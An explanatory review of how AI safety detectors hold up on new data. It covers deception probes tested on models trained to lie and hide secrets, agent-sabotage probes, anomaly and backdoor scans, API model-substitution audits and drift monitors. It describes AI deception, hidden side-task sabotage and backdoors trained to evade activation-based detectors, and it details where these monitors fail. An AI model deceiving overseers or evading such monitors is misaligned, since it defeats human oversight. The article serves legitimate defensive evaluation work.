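With the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples were randomly drawn. The released version of MTK fixes one random draw for each model. By average AUROC, that draw ranked first of 50 for three models and second for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but a user who draws a new reference set will probably get somewhat worse results.

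### From prompted lies to trained ones

In the tests of jailbreak detectors, the main change was to the harmless text. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, also changed the lies when they tested deception detectors.

They first evaluated detectors on prompted lying in 31 open models. The models answered trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, and they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then trained 13 models, covering seven hidden behaviors, to keep a secret and deny it. One treats every user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine word forms when it translates into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. They counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that the model knew the denial was false.

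Three of their four detectors had thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on Alpaca. The first is the activation probe that scores every token of an answer. The second, a "Did-You-Lie" probe, asks the model whether it just lied and uses the activations at its yes or no. The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and classifies the model by the probabilities it gives to each reply. The results are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

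| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained | Best balanced accuracy at the trained AUROC, if scores are bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 | 0.59 |

The fourth detector, a separate model that reads the written reasoning, did much better on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because the test included only lies that the written reasoning revealed.

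Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the 1% false-alarm rate held. A value of 0.85 could mean 71% detection at 1% false alarms, or 85% detection at 15%. A detector can score 0.52 by flagging almost nothing or by flagging almost everything.

### Lost signal or a misplaced threshold?

We estimated the right-hand column of the table; the study does not report it. Our estimate assumes that scores for honest answers and lies follow bell curves with equal spread, and it treats the medians as if they described one typical model. On those assumptions, the best threshold would raise the activation probe's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.68. The remaining gap to the original 0.85, about half of the fall, is ranking loss, which no threshold could undo.

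Even the threshold that raises balanced accuracy to 0.68 would be of little practical use, because it also flags about 32% of honest answers. At an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that kept false alarms at exactly 1% would catch about 8% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, which is close to the observed 0.52. The Alpaca threshold may therefore have kept its false-alarm rate on the new text, and the probe may have missed lies only because it no longer separated them well from honest answers.

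Nearly all of the Did-You-Lie probe's drop in performance seems to come from ranking examples less accurately, since its balanced accuracy of 0.65 is already close to the best any threshold could achieve. The same is true of the unrelated-questions detector, whose AUROC of 0.62 means that changing the threshold could improve its balanced accuracy only slightly.

A rerun by Cooney and colleagues helps explain why the ranking got worse. They gave an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender through a system prompt, without any extra training. The activation probe still failed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems unable to detect this style of lie whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline.

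Other tests also suggest that detectors become worse at ranking lies above honest answers. Cooney and colleagues report that balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings in earlier tests on Liars' Bench, a benchmark of prompted and trained lying. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a generic deception probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 on a dataset in which the model contradicts known facts under pressure to 0.984 on one in which it follows an instruction to lie. At 0.374, lies tend to score lower than honest answers. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain plenty of information that separates lies from honest answers, although a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can succeed by using some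 quirk of that dataset.

A probe can score below chance solely because of the examples it was fitted to. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. On the same activations, a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The true answer and the answer the model was trained to give are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so conversations with allies alone can't determine which of the two the probe tracks. This was an easy case, since the bit appeared in the prompt and the better probe had about twice as many examples. Still, a failed lie detector is weak evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

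### A more favorable case

Better training data and a more flexible probe recovered much of the performance that Cooney and colleagues' probes had lost. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The text of each transcript shows whether the model's final statement contradicts common knowledge or something the model had been told. Their strongest probes use six layers of the model and every token of the last exchange, whereas a standard linear probe uses one layer. On the seven hidden behaviors from the UK study, one of these probes had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two evaluations used somewhat different questions and models, so not all of the gap is due to the probe.

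Detection was less impressive at a strict threshold. In a harder comparison, where the honest answers were denials of goals the model didn't have, each threshold was set to flag 2% of the model's own honest answers. The same design then caught a median of 40% of the lies, ranging from 5% to 94% depending on the hidden behavior.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' main results concern sabotage by AI agents, where a model pursues a hidden side task while doing legitimate work. The best probe on one large model caught 73% of the steps after the side task began, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they set the threshold using the harmless steps of the same episodes they tested on. This guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate in the test, and the result doesn't show how the probe would perform in a new environment.

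They did apply existing thresholds to new text in two other experiments. For each probe, they set the threshold at the score that 5% of held-out honest transcripts from their own collection exceeded, and kept it fixed.

- **Multiple-choice questions with a planted hint.** The model gives an answer it doesn't believe because of the hint. On the larger models, the most flexible probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies, with false alarms between 0% and 7%. On the two smallest models, two of the four probe designs flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers.
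- **Politically sensitive questions put to Chinese models.** On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, two designs caught 86% to 100% of false answers, with false alarms of at most 4%. On the 2-billion-parameter model, three of the four designs flagged most honest answers.

These thresholds held up much better than the ones from Dolly. A likely reason is that the probes score the model's reply to a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and most of the calibration transcripts end with a similar exchange. The scored text therefore changes less than the conversation before it. The political test was also easier than real use would be, because it left out the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge model didn't rate as clearly truthful or clearly false. Borderline honest answers would probably raise more false alarms.

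### What counts as one false alarm?

A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it counts tokens, turns or whole conversations, and a threshold set for one may not hold for another. Cooney and colleagues found this error in an earlier probe's code, which set the threshold on single tokens instead of on averages over answers. Detection fell from 96% to 73.2% when they corrected it, so the old threshold must have been too low. This is surprising because single-token scores vary more than answer averages and should normally give a higher threshold. The reason may be that long answers supply most of the tokens, so a short answer with a high average barely affects a threshold based on tokens, but it counts as much as any other when each answer has one score.

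*AgentDecept* has a similar complication because, for its falsification probe, it measures false alarms per neutral turn of a conversation but detections per complete run. The probe's detection rate is 56.8% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if false alarms on different turns were independent, about 28% of honest runs would have at least one false alarm at the 2% rate, and about 15% at the 1% rate. Turns in the same run are probably correlated, so the true figures are likely to be lower, but an operator who reviews whole runs should expect more false alarms than the nominal rate.

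The detection rates are also imprecise, because they come from only 37 deceptive runs. The probe caught 21 of them at one threshold and 7 at the other. As with the SAA attacks, many of the deceptive runs seem to score close to the threshold, and at 5% per turn the probe caught all 37.

### Misbehavior or merely new inputs?

Most of these detectors are trained on examples of the behavior they are meant to catch, but mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behavior. In a common version, the tester records a model's activations on trusted inputs, computes their average and how they usually vary, and scores each new input by how far its activations are from that average. This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, is scaled by the usual amount of variation in each direction. The method could in principle catch misbehavior nobody has seen before, but it can also give high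 scores to harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

This can happen even in a detector that stores malicious examples, such as MTK. On three of the four models, SAA attacks had fewer malicious neighbors than harmless prompts did. When MTK catches such an attack, it is because the pattern is unusual, not because the prompt resembles known attacks.

Johnston and colleagues tested the general method on "quirky" models, which they trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains a name such as Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contains a name such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names. They then used hard questions with other names to measure whether Bob-like prompts scored above Alice-like ones.

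Results varied widely by task. Some detectors separated the two groups perfectly on arithmetic. Detectors for Llama 3.1 8B averaged AUROCs of 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on questions about the sentiment of a text, both about chance. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 across all tasks on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. If the detectors identified wrong answers, they should do better on questions where the two rules disagree, but they did slightly worse. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, AUROC was 0.79 where the rules disagreed and 0.83 where they agreed, and Llama showed the same pattern. The method is also meant to flag the faulty rule when it happens to be right, so this result doesn't prove that the method failed. But we would also expect this result if the detectors mainly picked up the unfamiliar kind of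 name. In an earlier version of the test, which used only "Alice" and "Bob", detection was easier on nearly every task, so some of that performance probably came from the names.

The experiment does not show the detector's false-alarm rate on new text. The honest test prompts were new to the detector, with harder questions and different names. But AUROC compares them only with the anomalous test prompts, so it would stay high even if a threshold set on the easy questions flagged every honest test prompt.

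*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* doesn't use activations, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss, a measure of error, on a test input and on trusted inputs. For the test input, it computes the loss against the model's original output, so it needs no correct answer. If the model handles the test input in the usual way, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests the output depends on parts of the model that the trusted inputs don't use. On language models with several types of backdoor, AUROC was consistently 0.98 or higher, including on models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

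In theory, the method should work well on backdoors, because a hidden behavior that leaves normal performance intact has to depend on directions in the weights that barely affect trusted inputs, and the score emphasizes those directions. But a harmless input from an unfamiliar domain may depend on them too. In image models, the method also flagged ordinary images from outside the training distribution. When the study compared inputs with one another, the different kinds of anomaly formed separate clusters, so an operator with some labeled examples might be able to tell an unfamiliar image from a backdoored one. The study found this separation in an image classifier, and language models might not show it.

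## Can tests for swapped or tampered models tell a harmless change from a real one?

A test for swapped or tampered models can tell a harmless change from a real one only if the tester decides in advance which changes are harmless and uses a score that those changes barely affect. The simplest tests check whether the served model is identical to a reference copy, and honest providers can fail them because of a temperature setting or a system prompt. A test from October 2026 that allows for such settings flagged ordinary honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. It caught most of the swaps in its evaluation but missed one almost completely. Scans for backdoors have the same problem and much less data about what is normal.

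### Is the served model identical to the reference copy?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audits an API by comparing two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several completions from each. The null hypothesis is that the API and the reference copy have the same probability distribution over completions.

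The test needs a measure of how similar two completions are. The measure that worked best counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. The test statistic is then

D = (average similarity of two reference completions) + (average similarity of two API completions) − 2 × (average similarity of one of each),

where every pair answers the same prompt. If the models are identical, a mixed pair is on average as similar as any other pair, and D averages zero. If the API serves something else, D tends to rise. Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. To get a p-value, Gao and colleagues drew both samples from the reference copy 1,000 times and checked how often D was at least as large as in the real comparison.

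The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt. Gao and colleagues then used it in the summer of 2024 to audit 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's version of one Llama model, and it flagged 11.

The rank test by Zhu and colleagues scores each response by the average log-rank of its tokens, where rank 1 is the most probable token under the local copy. With 100 prompts and 100 local responses to each, it detected 4-bit quantization better than MMD on most of the models tested. It flagged 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an unchanged model.

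### Honest providers that fail

Both tests assume that the provider uses the same decoding settings as the auditor. Providers often choose their own settings and don't document them. They may lower the temperature, exclude improbable tokens, penalize repetition, add a default system prompt or store the weights at lower precision. Any of these changes can make the null hypothesis false, in which case the tests will correctly reject it given enough requests.

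A change of hardware alone may make these tests reject more often. Zhu and colleagues compared each of three models with itself on a different type of chip. At a nominal 5% level, their rank test rejected in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials and MMD in 8.4% to 14.2%. They count an endpoint as different only if the test rejects in more than half of repeated trials, and Gao and colleagues use a similar rule. Such rules tolerate only small mismatches.

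A test can reject a model over a difference that is trivial to users. One provider's API for Mistral omitted the space at the start of each response. The MMD test compares responses position by position, so the missing space misaligned everything after it, and the test rejected in every trial. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21.1%. Their own test rejected in only 18.8% of trials even without the space, because a missing space barely changes the average rank of a response's tokens.

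Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, directly measured how settings affect a test for swapped models. The test uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as a random number from a small range, because different models favor different options. It compares 50 answers per prompt from the suspect endpoint with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted one. With matching settings, it told 16 models apart, including models from the same family.

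They then kept the correct model and changed only its configuration, in 26 ways. The changes they call minor included a neutral system prompt, a slightly different temperature and a shorter output limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under every minor change, but some of them caused frequent rejections for the other three models. Under moderate changes, such as instructions to answer directly or in a structured format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. GPT-6-Sol passed no audits under the large changes. An auditor would want to reject some of these because they dictate the answer, such as an instruction always to pick the first option, but the large changes also included a neutral persona and a long neutral context.

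Auditors can't infer the cause of a difference from its size either. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's completions varied less than those of the reference copy, which could have resulted from a lower temperature than the auditors had requested or from several other changes. Miao and colleagues conclude that a test of this kind can't by itself distinguish substitution from other changes in how a provider serves a model. That is acceptable for some purposes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) deliberately look for any change, whatever its cause.

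### A null hypothesis that covers many configurations

An auditor who wants to accuse a provider of swapping models needs a different null hypothesis. Let C be the set of configurations that the auditor regards as legitimate. The composite null hypothesis is that the promised model produced the responses under some configuration in C. The auditor doesn't know which configuration the provider uses, so a test is valid if its false-alarm rate is at most α under every configuration in C.

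Gao and colleagues used a small version of this in their audits of real endpoints. Their set contained the promised model at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and they rejected an endpoint only if the MMD test rejected both versions. If a provider honestly serves the 16-bit version, the comparison with that version rejects with probability at most α, and requiring a second rejection cannot raise that probability. The same argument works for any number of configurations. An auditor can also use a single score and set its threshold to the highest that any configuration needs.

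Accounting for the configurations in C lowers the detection rate. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 under default settings, but 2 when an honest provider penalizes repetition. A threshold of 1.645, calibrated for 5% false alarms on default settings alone, would flag that provider in 64% of audits. Raising the threshold to 3.645 would reduce this to 5%, but it would also reduce the detection rate for a swapped model that averages 3 from 91% to 26%. Each configuration added to C can raise the threshold further, so the auditor needs a score that legitimate settings don't change much.

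The auditor also has to decide what belongs in C, and data can't determine that choice. If one auditor includes quantization and another leaves it out, the same quantized endpoint can satisfy the first auditor's null hypothesis and violate the second's, even if both tests work perfectly.

### When a trivial rewording causes a rejection

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, found the same problem with a single question. When they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, it answered yes 87.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". They collected 168,700 answers to each version, and a test of equal rates gave a p-value close to zero. By a direct calculation, about 210 answers per version should be enough to reject equality 80% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A provider that wraps users' messages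 in its own template also changes the wording of the query, so an API audit could fail for the same reason.

Their remedy is a composite null made of wordings that the user regards as equivalent. The tester samples m of these wordings, collects r answers to each, and estimates each wording's rate of yes answers. The test statistic is the distance from the new query's rate to the nearest of them:

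T = min over j of |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|,

where p̂ⱼ is the estimated rate for wording j and p̂′ is the rate for the new query. The test rejects if T exceeds a tolerance ε.

The tester needs enough wordings that a legitimate query will usually have a close neighbor. Suppose the rates for equivalent wordings are spread evenly between a and b. A sampled wording then falls within ε of a legitimate query with probability at least ε/(b − a), so the probability that all m wordings miss it is at most

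(1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ.

If the rates run from 0.85 to 0.95 and ε is 0.02, keeping this below 5% takes at least 14 wordings. This calculation treats the rates as known. In practice, r also has to grow faster than the square of m, or errors in the estimates could cause false alarms. Those errors also lower the detection rate, because with many wordings, one inaccurate estimate may be close to the new query's rate by chance.

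Acharyya and colleagues built their set of equivalent wordings from different titles, forms of Fisher's name and similar phrases. The new test rejected "R.A. Fisher" much less often. It still reliably rejected wordings that called Fisher a eugenicist, and with enough answers it also rejected "geneticist". Their set counts "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician", which shows how much the test depends on the user's judgment.

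The experiment took about 20 million prompts and cost about $200 for a single yes-or-no question. The guarantee also assumes evenly spread rates, but the measured rates were not. Extending the approach to free text and thousands of prompts would require a cheaper way to account for harmless variation.

### A score that harmless settings barely affect

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a composite null to test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. They observed that an honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all responses together, while a substitute model adds individual responses that remain unusual under the promised model at any temperature. Their test tries to remove the common shift and then count the unusual responses. It requires the promised model's weights, but needs only text from the API.

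**Scoring each response.** The auditor runs the response through the promised model and computes the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature T. Some surprise is normal, particularly at high temperatures, so the auditor subtracts the surprisal that the model's own probabilities would lead one to expect at that position. The response's standardized score is

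z(T) = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √Σ(variance of surprisal),

with both sums running over its tokens. If the promised model wrote the response at temperature T, the score should have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. For example, a response with a total surprisal of 48, an expected total of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 3.6.

The auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch by computing these scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeping the one at which they add up to nearly zero. If the auditor assumes a temperature of 1.0 but the provider uses 0.7, the responses will mostly look too predictable at 1.0 and ordinary at 0.7. A repetition penalty or a system prompt doesn't correspond exactly to any temperature, but the fit still removes the average shift it causes.

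The auditor counts the responses that score above 3 at the fitted temperature. If honest scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 would contain 0.27 such responses on average.

To set the threshold, the auditor generates responses locally under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differ in temperature, sampling cutoff, penalties, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and records the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the largest of these percentiles, and the test flags any endpoint whose count exceeds it. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for every configuration in the set, apart from simulation error.

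The thresholds for 200 requests were between 5 and 8 high scores. An auditor who relied on the bell curve would have set the threshold at 1 and flagged any endpoint with two. Under some legitimate configurations, honest responses evidently get high scores far more often than the bell curve predicts, so auditors need the simulations.

The temperature fit matters just as much. When Mei and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1, the threshold had to cover every legitimate temperature, and detection fell to zero in three of their four settings. The fitting method also matters. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to estimate a temperature, gave nearly the same temperatures but counted some responses more heavily than others. It left more honest responses in the tail, which required higher thresholds. In the most affected setting, the threshold rose from 5 to 10 and the detection rate fell by 63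 percentage points.

### Results on real providers

Mei and colleagues tested endpoints for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using short responses at fixed settings and longer responses at each provider's default settings. To measure detection, they replaced 10% of responses with real output from a substitute model. In the table below, the substitute for Qwen is its previous release, served by an outside provider, and the substitute for Gemma is a cheaper model from the same family.

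| Model and maximum response length | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint | Detection with 200 requests | Detection with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

They tried 16 combinations of substitute and setting. With 200 requests, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of them, and the median was 99%. An audit of this size cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

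The false-alarm rates come from 26 endpoints, and the highest is slightly above the nominal 5%. An honest endpoint with a rate of 6.9% would fail three or four weekly audits a year. The 26 endpoints may not all be honest, because Mei and colleagues classified them from the providers' documentation and a short check that they obeyed the requested temperature. They analyzed ten less conventional endpoints separately, with less reassuring results. One, which adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, even though the set of legitimate configurations included a system prompt, so including one prompt evidently doesn't cover all others.

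Precision had mixed effects. The set of legitimate configurations included 4-bit weights, and three Qwen endpoints that use a 4-bit format almost never failed. But with long responses, five 4-bit Gemma endpoints each failed between 2% and 53% of their audits. Some of these Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt, so quantization may not be the only cause.

With thresholds calibrated to cover the same legitimate configurations, the older tests, MMD and the rank test, flagged none of the simulated audits with 10% substitution. Their false-alarm rates were at most 0.5%, far below the target, because the most unusual legitimate configuration had pushed the thresholds so high. The comparison covers only short responses and uses Mei and colleagues' own adaptations of the tests. They also ran MMD with sampling closer to its original design, and it still detected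 nothing when the provider replaced 25% of responses. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, in which the auditor knew the settings, but they show that the older scores respond too strongly to settings to remain useful when the auditor doesn't know them.

API-TAIL's worst result was for Qwen's previous release, served from the developer's own platform. With long responses, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and 25% of responses replaced. When an outside provider served the same old release, the test detected 10% replacement in 69% of audits with only 200 requests. Detection can therefore depend on how a provider serves the substitute. One possible explanation is that the developer's default settings produce text with few tokens that are improbable under the newer model, but Mei and colleagues don't establish the cause.

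The list of legitimate configurations can also be too short. Without the five configurations that use penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short responses. The list included penalties partly because an earlier study by the same researchers found that this endpoint uses one. That is a sensible way to build the list, but it means the 3.5% false-alarm rate for this endpoint isn't an entirely independent test of the list. The test could still often flag a legitimate provider that uses a setting missing from the list.

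### Backdoor scans and clean fine-tunes

An auditor who holds a model's weights can ignore temperatures and system prompts, but fine-tuning still causes harmless variation, because two honest developers can change the same base model in different ways. Khilar's scan allows for this by standardizing each token's value against clean fine-tunes. In a comparison on three backdoored models, a word from the trigger ranked first every time with standardized values and never with raw ones. The clean fine-tunes didn't need to share the suspect model's task, which makes such a baseline easier to obtain.

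They did need a similar training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate raised false alarms, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

A likely reason is that the scan subtracts a clean reference model's weight changes from the suspect's. Fine-tunes of the same base share many changes, and these mostly cancel when both models have changed by similar amounts. If the suspect has changed only a quarter as much, about three quarters of the shared change remains, and the scan treats it as unusual.

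Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the median size among clean models before the subtraction. The scan then flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still detected every backdoored model in that run. Like API-TAIL's temperature fit, the rescaling uses the suspect model itself to estimate a harmless difference and removes that difference before scoring. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even if the true rate were 39%, all six would pass about 5% of the time.

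The amount of normal variation also depends on the base model. Under a single recipe, the size of clean weight changes ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median for SmolLM2, but from 0.60 to 1.27 times for Qwen2.5. The weakest backdoor on Qwen2.5 scored 1.34 times the threshold, which was set from a single clean model. At individual layers, the highest score from one clean model could be two to three times that from another. These layer scores aren't directly comparable with the overall threshold, but they suggest that adding one more clean model could raise the threshold above the backdoor's score.

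More normalization can make a scan worse. Some layers produce higher scores than others even in clean models, so Khilar tried dividing each layer's scores by that layer's highest clean score. On ordinary backdoors, the scan then identified the trigger in three of eight models instead of all eight. The layers that change most during fine-tuning have high clean scores but also carry the strongest signs of the trigger, so the division removed much of the signal along with the noise.

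### Reference models and accidental triggers

TrojAI, a much larger effort, also found that weight scans depend on reference models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran this multi-year program on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis works best "on smaller models when reference sets are available" and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which used data from TrojAI and other sources, found that normalization was particularly effective when combined with subtracting a reference model.

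Better calibration may not make these detectors work on larger models. Khilar tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters, and cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the drop means the detector's scores ranked cases less accurately, which adjusting the threshold would not fix.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, arguably the most successful alternative in TrojAI's competitions. It did comparatively well as models grew, though it takes far more computation. But a successful search doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. TrojAI's researchers found that untampered models can develop "natural Trojans" when they learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able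 to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so flagging the model is correct if the auditor is deciding whether it is safe to deploy, but a false alarm if the auditor is investigating sabotage.

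## Why do drift monitors raise alarms when nothing has gone wrong?

A drift monitor compares a system's recent scores with a baseline from an earlier period. It can raise false alarms for three reasons, each with a remedy that doesn't fix the other two. First, the monitor may test so often that chance alone eventually produces an alarm. The remedy is a test designed to run continuously. Second, its calculations may ignore the error in an estimated baseline. The remedy is a wider margin of error. Third, the scores may really have changed, but for a harmless reason. The remedy is a more representative baseline.

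### Testing again and again

Each time someone runs a test at a nominal 5% level on an unchanged system, it has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Thirty independent daily tests therefore have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of raising at least one. Over a year of daily tests at this level, the expected number is about 18, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that false alarms are almost certain.

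Many monitors run a test after every new score, using a rolling window of recent scores. Successive windows overlap heavily, so each extra test adds less risk of a false alarm than an independent test would, but the risk still accumulates over many tests. In a June 2026 experiment, Li measured this effect with 200 "anchors", fixed answers that people had already graded. A language model judge re-graded one randomly chosen anchor for every five items in a stream of 1,200, and the monitor tracked the gap between the judge's grade and the human one. In the streams without drift, neither the anchors nor the judge changed, so every alarm was false. A rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compared the recent gap with the baseline after each new grade, at a nominal 5% level. It raised an alarm in 75% of these streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

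Alarms from the same z-test were weak evidence of a change, because it also raised them in most unchanged streams. When the judge did change, a quarter of the way through, the z-test raised an alarm in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false one.

A team that knows how many tests it will run can divide the 5% among them, a method called a Bonferroni correction. Thirty daily tests would each use a level of about 0.17%. The team can also run the monitor over many unchanged streams, record its highest value in each, and set the threshold from those maxima. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) did this with 50 streams for each of four classifiers, aiming for about 3% false alarms. The actual rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Fifty streams are too few to set such a threshold precisely. The threshold also applies only to streams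 as long as the simulated ones, and a deployed monitor may run for years.

### A bet that can't win on average

A betting test controls false alarms over any length of time. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each new score x, it chooses the size of its bet, λ, and then multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(x − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline mean. Suppose μ₀ is 0.50 and λ is 1. A score of 0.60 multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and a score of 0.40 multiplies it by 0.9. If scores still average 0.50, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the bet, provided that the monitor chose λ before it saw the score. The wealth therefore can't grow on average. If scores have risen, the multiplier averages more than 1 and a well-chosen bet makes the wealth grow. A second bet with the opposite sign covers a fall.

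The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Across many such monitors on unchanged systems, each of which stops betting if it reaches 20, the average wealth still can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those alone would bring the average above 1, so at most 5% ever can, however long they run. This is Ville's inequality. Statisticians call the wealth an e-process and call the guarantee "anytime-valid" because it holds even if the operator checks after every score and stops whenever they like.

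On the first dataset, Li ran ten of these bets at once, one in each direction for each of five grading criteria. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 10%, each bet had to reach 100 instead of 10. The test raised false alarms in 2 of 60 streams on each dataset, or about 3%. After a real update to the judge, its median delay on the first dataset was 498 items, compared with 130 for the z-test. A more traditional detector with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams also had low false-alarm rates, 8% and 3%, but it detected that update in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other.

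Some betting monitors give a weaker guarantee against false alarms. A single bet that has run for months on an unchanged system may have lost most of its wealth, which makes it slow to react when a change comes. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) therefore start a new bet at every step and add up the wealth of all of them. A threshold of 1/α then guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. A threshold of 20 could mean a false alarm after 20 observations on average, not a 5% chance of ever having one. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 observations before a false alarm, a team needs a threshold of 10,000.

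### Treating an estimated baseline as exact

A fixed error in the baseline mean matters more as the batch grows. That error usually comes from a small calibration set. Suppose a team estimates the baseline mean from 100 scores with standard deviation σ, and later compares it with the average of 10,000 new scores. If the team treats the baseline as exact, it uses a standard error of σ/√10,000, or 0.01σ, and a two-sided test at 5% flags any difference above about 0.02σ. But a mean from 100 scores is typically off by about 0.1σ, so the test flags an unchanged system about 85% of the time.

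The correct standard error includes the uncertainty in both averages:

SE = σ√(1/m + 1/n),

where m is the number of baseline scores and n the number of new ones. In the example it is 0.1005σ, ten times what the team assumed. The table shows what happens with 10,000 new scores and baselines of different sizes.

| Baseline scores | False alarms if the baseline is treated as exact | Change detected 80% of the time with the correct standard error |
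|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 0.28σ |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.09σ |
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.04σ |
| 100,000 | 6% | 0.03σ |

The correct formula restores the 5% false-alarm rate but can't make up for a small baseline. With 100 baseline scores, the test reliably detects only changes of about 0.28σ or more, and collecting more new scores barely helps.

Baseline error also causes false alarms, but in a different pattern from repeated testing, because every later comparison contains the same error. If the team treats the baseline as exact and its mean is off by 0.1σ, a daily test on 10,000 scores will raise an alarm almost every day. If the standard error includes the baseline's error, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is about 8%, compared with 79% for independent tests, because the thirty tests nearly always agree. Constant alarms from the first day therefore suggest a bad baseline, while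 scattered alarms suggest repeated testing.

A monitor can also raise a false alarm because the new batch is too small for its threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors on census data for 30 simulated days, drawing every daily batch from the reference data so there was no real drift. One of the detectors, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values into ten bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed.

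| Rows per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
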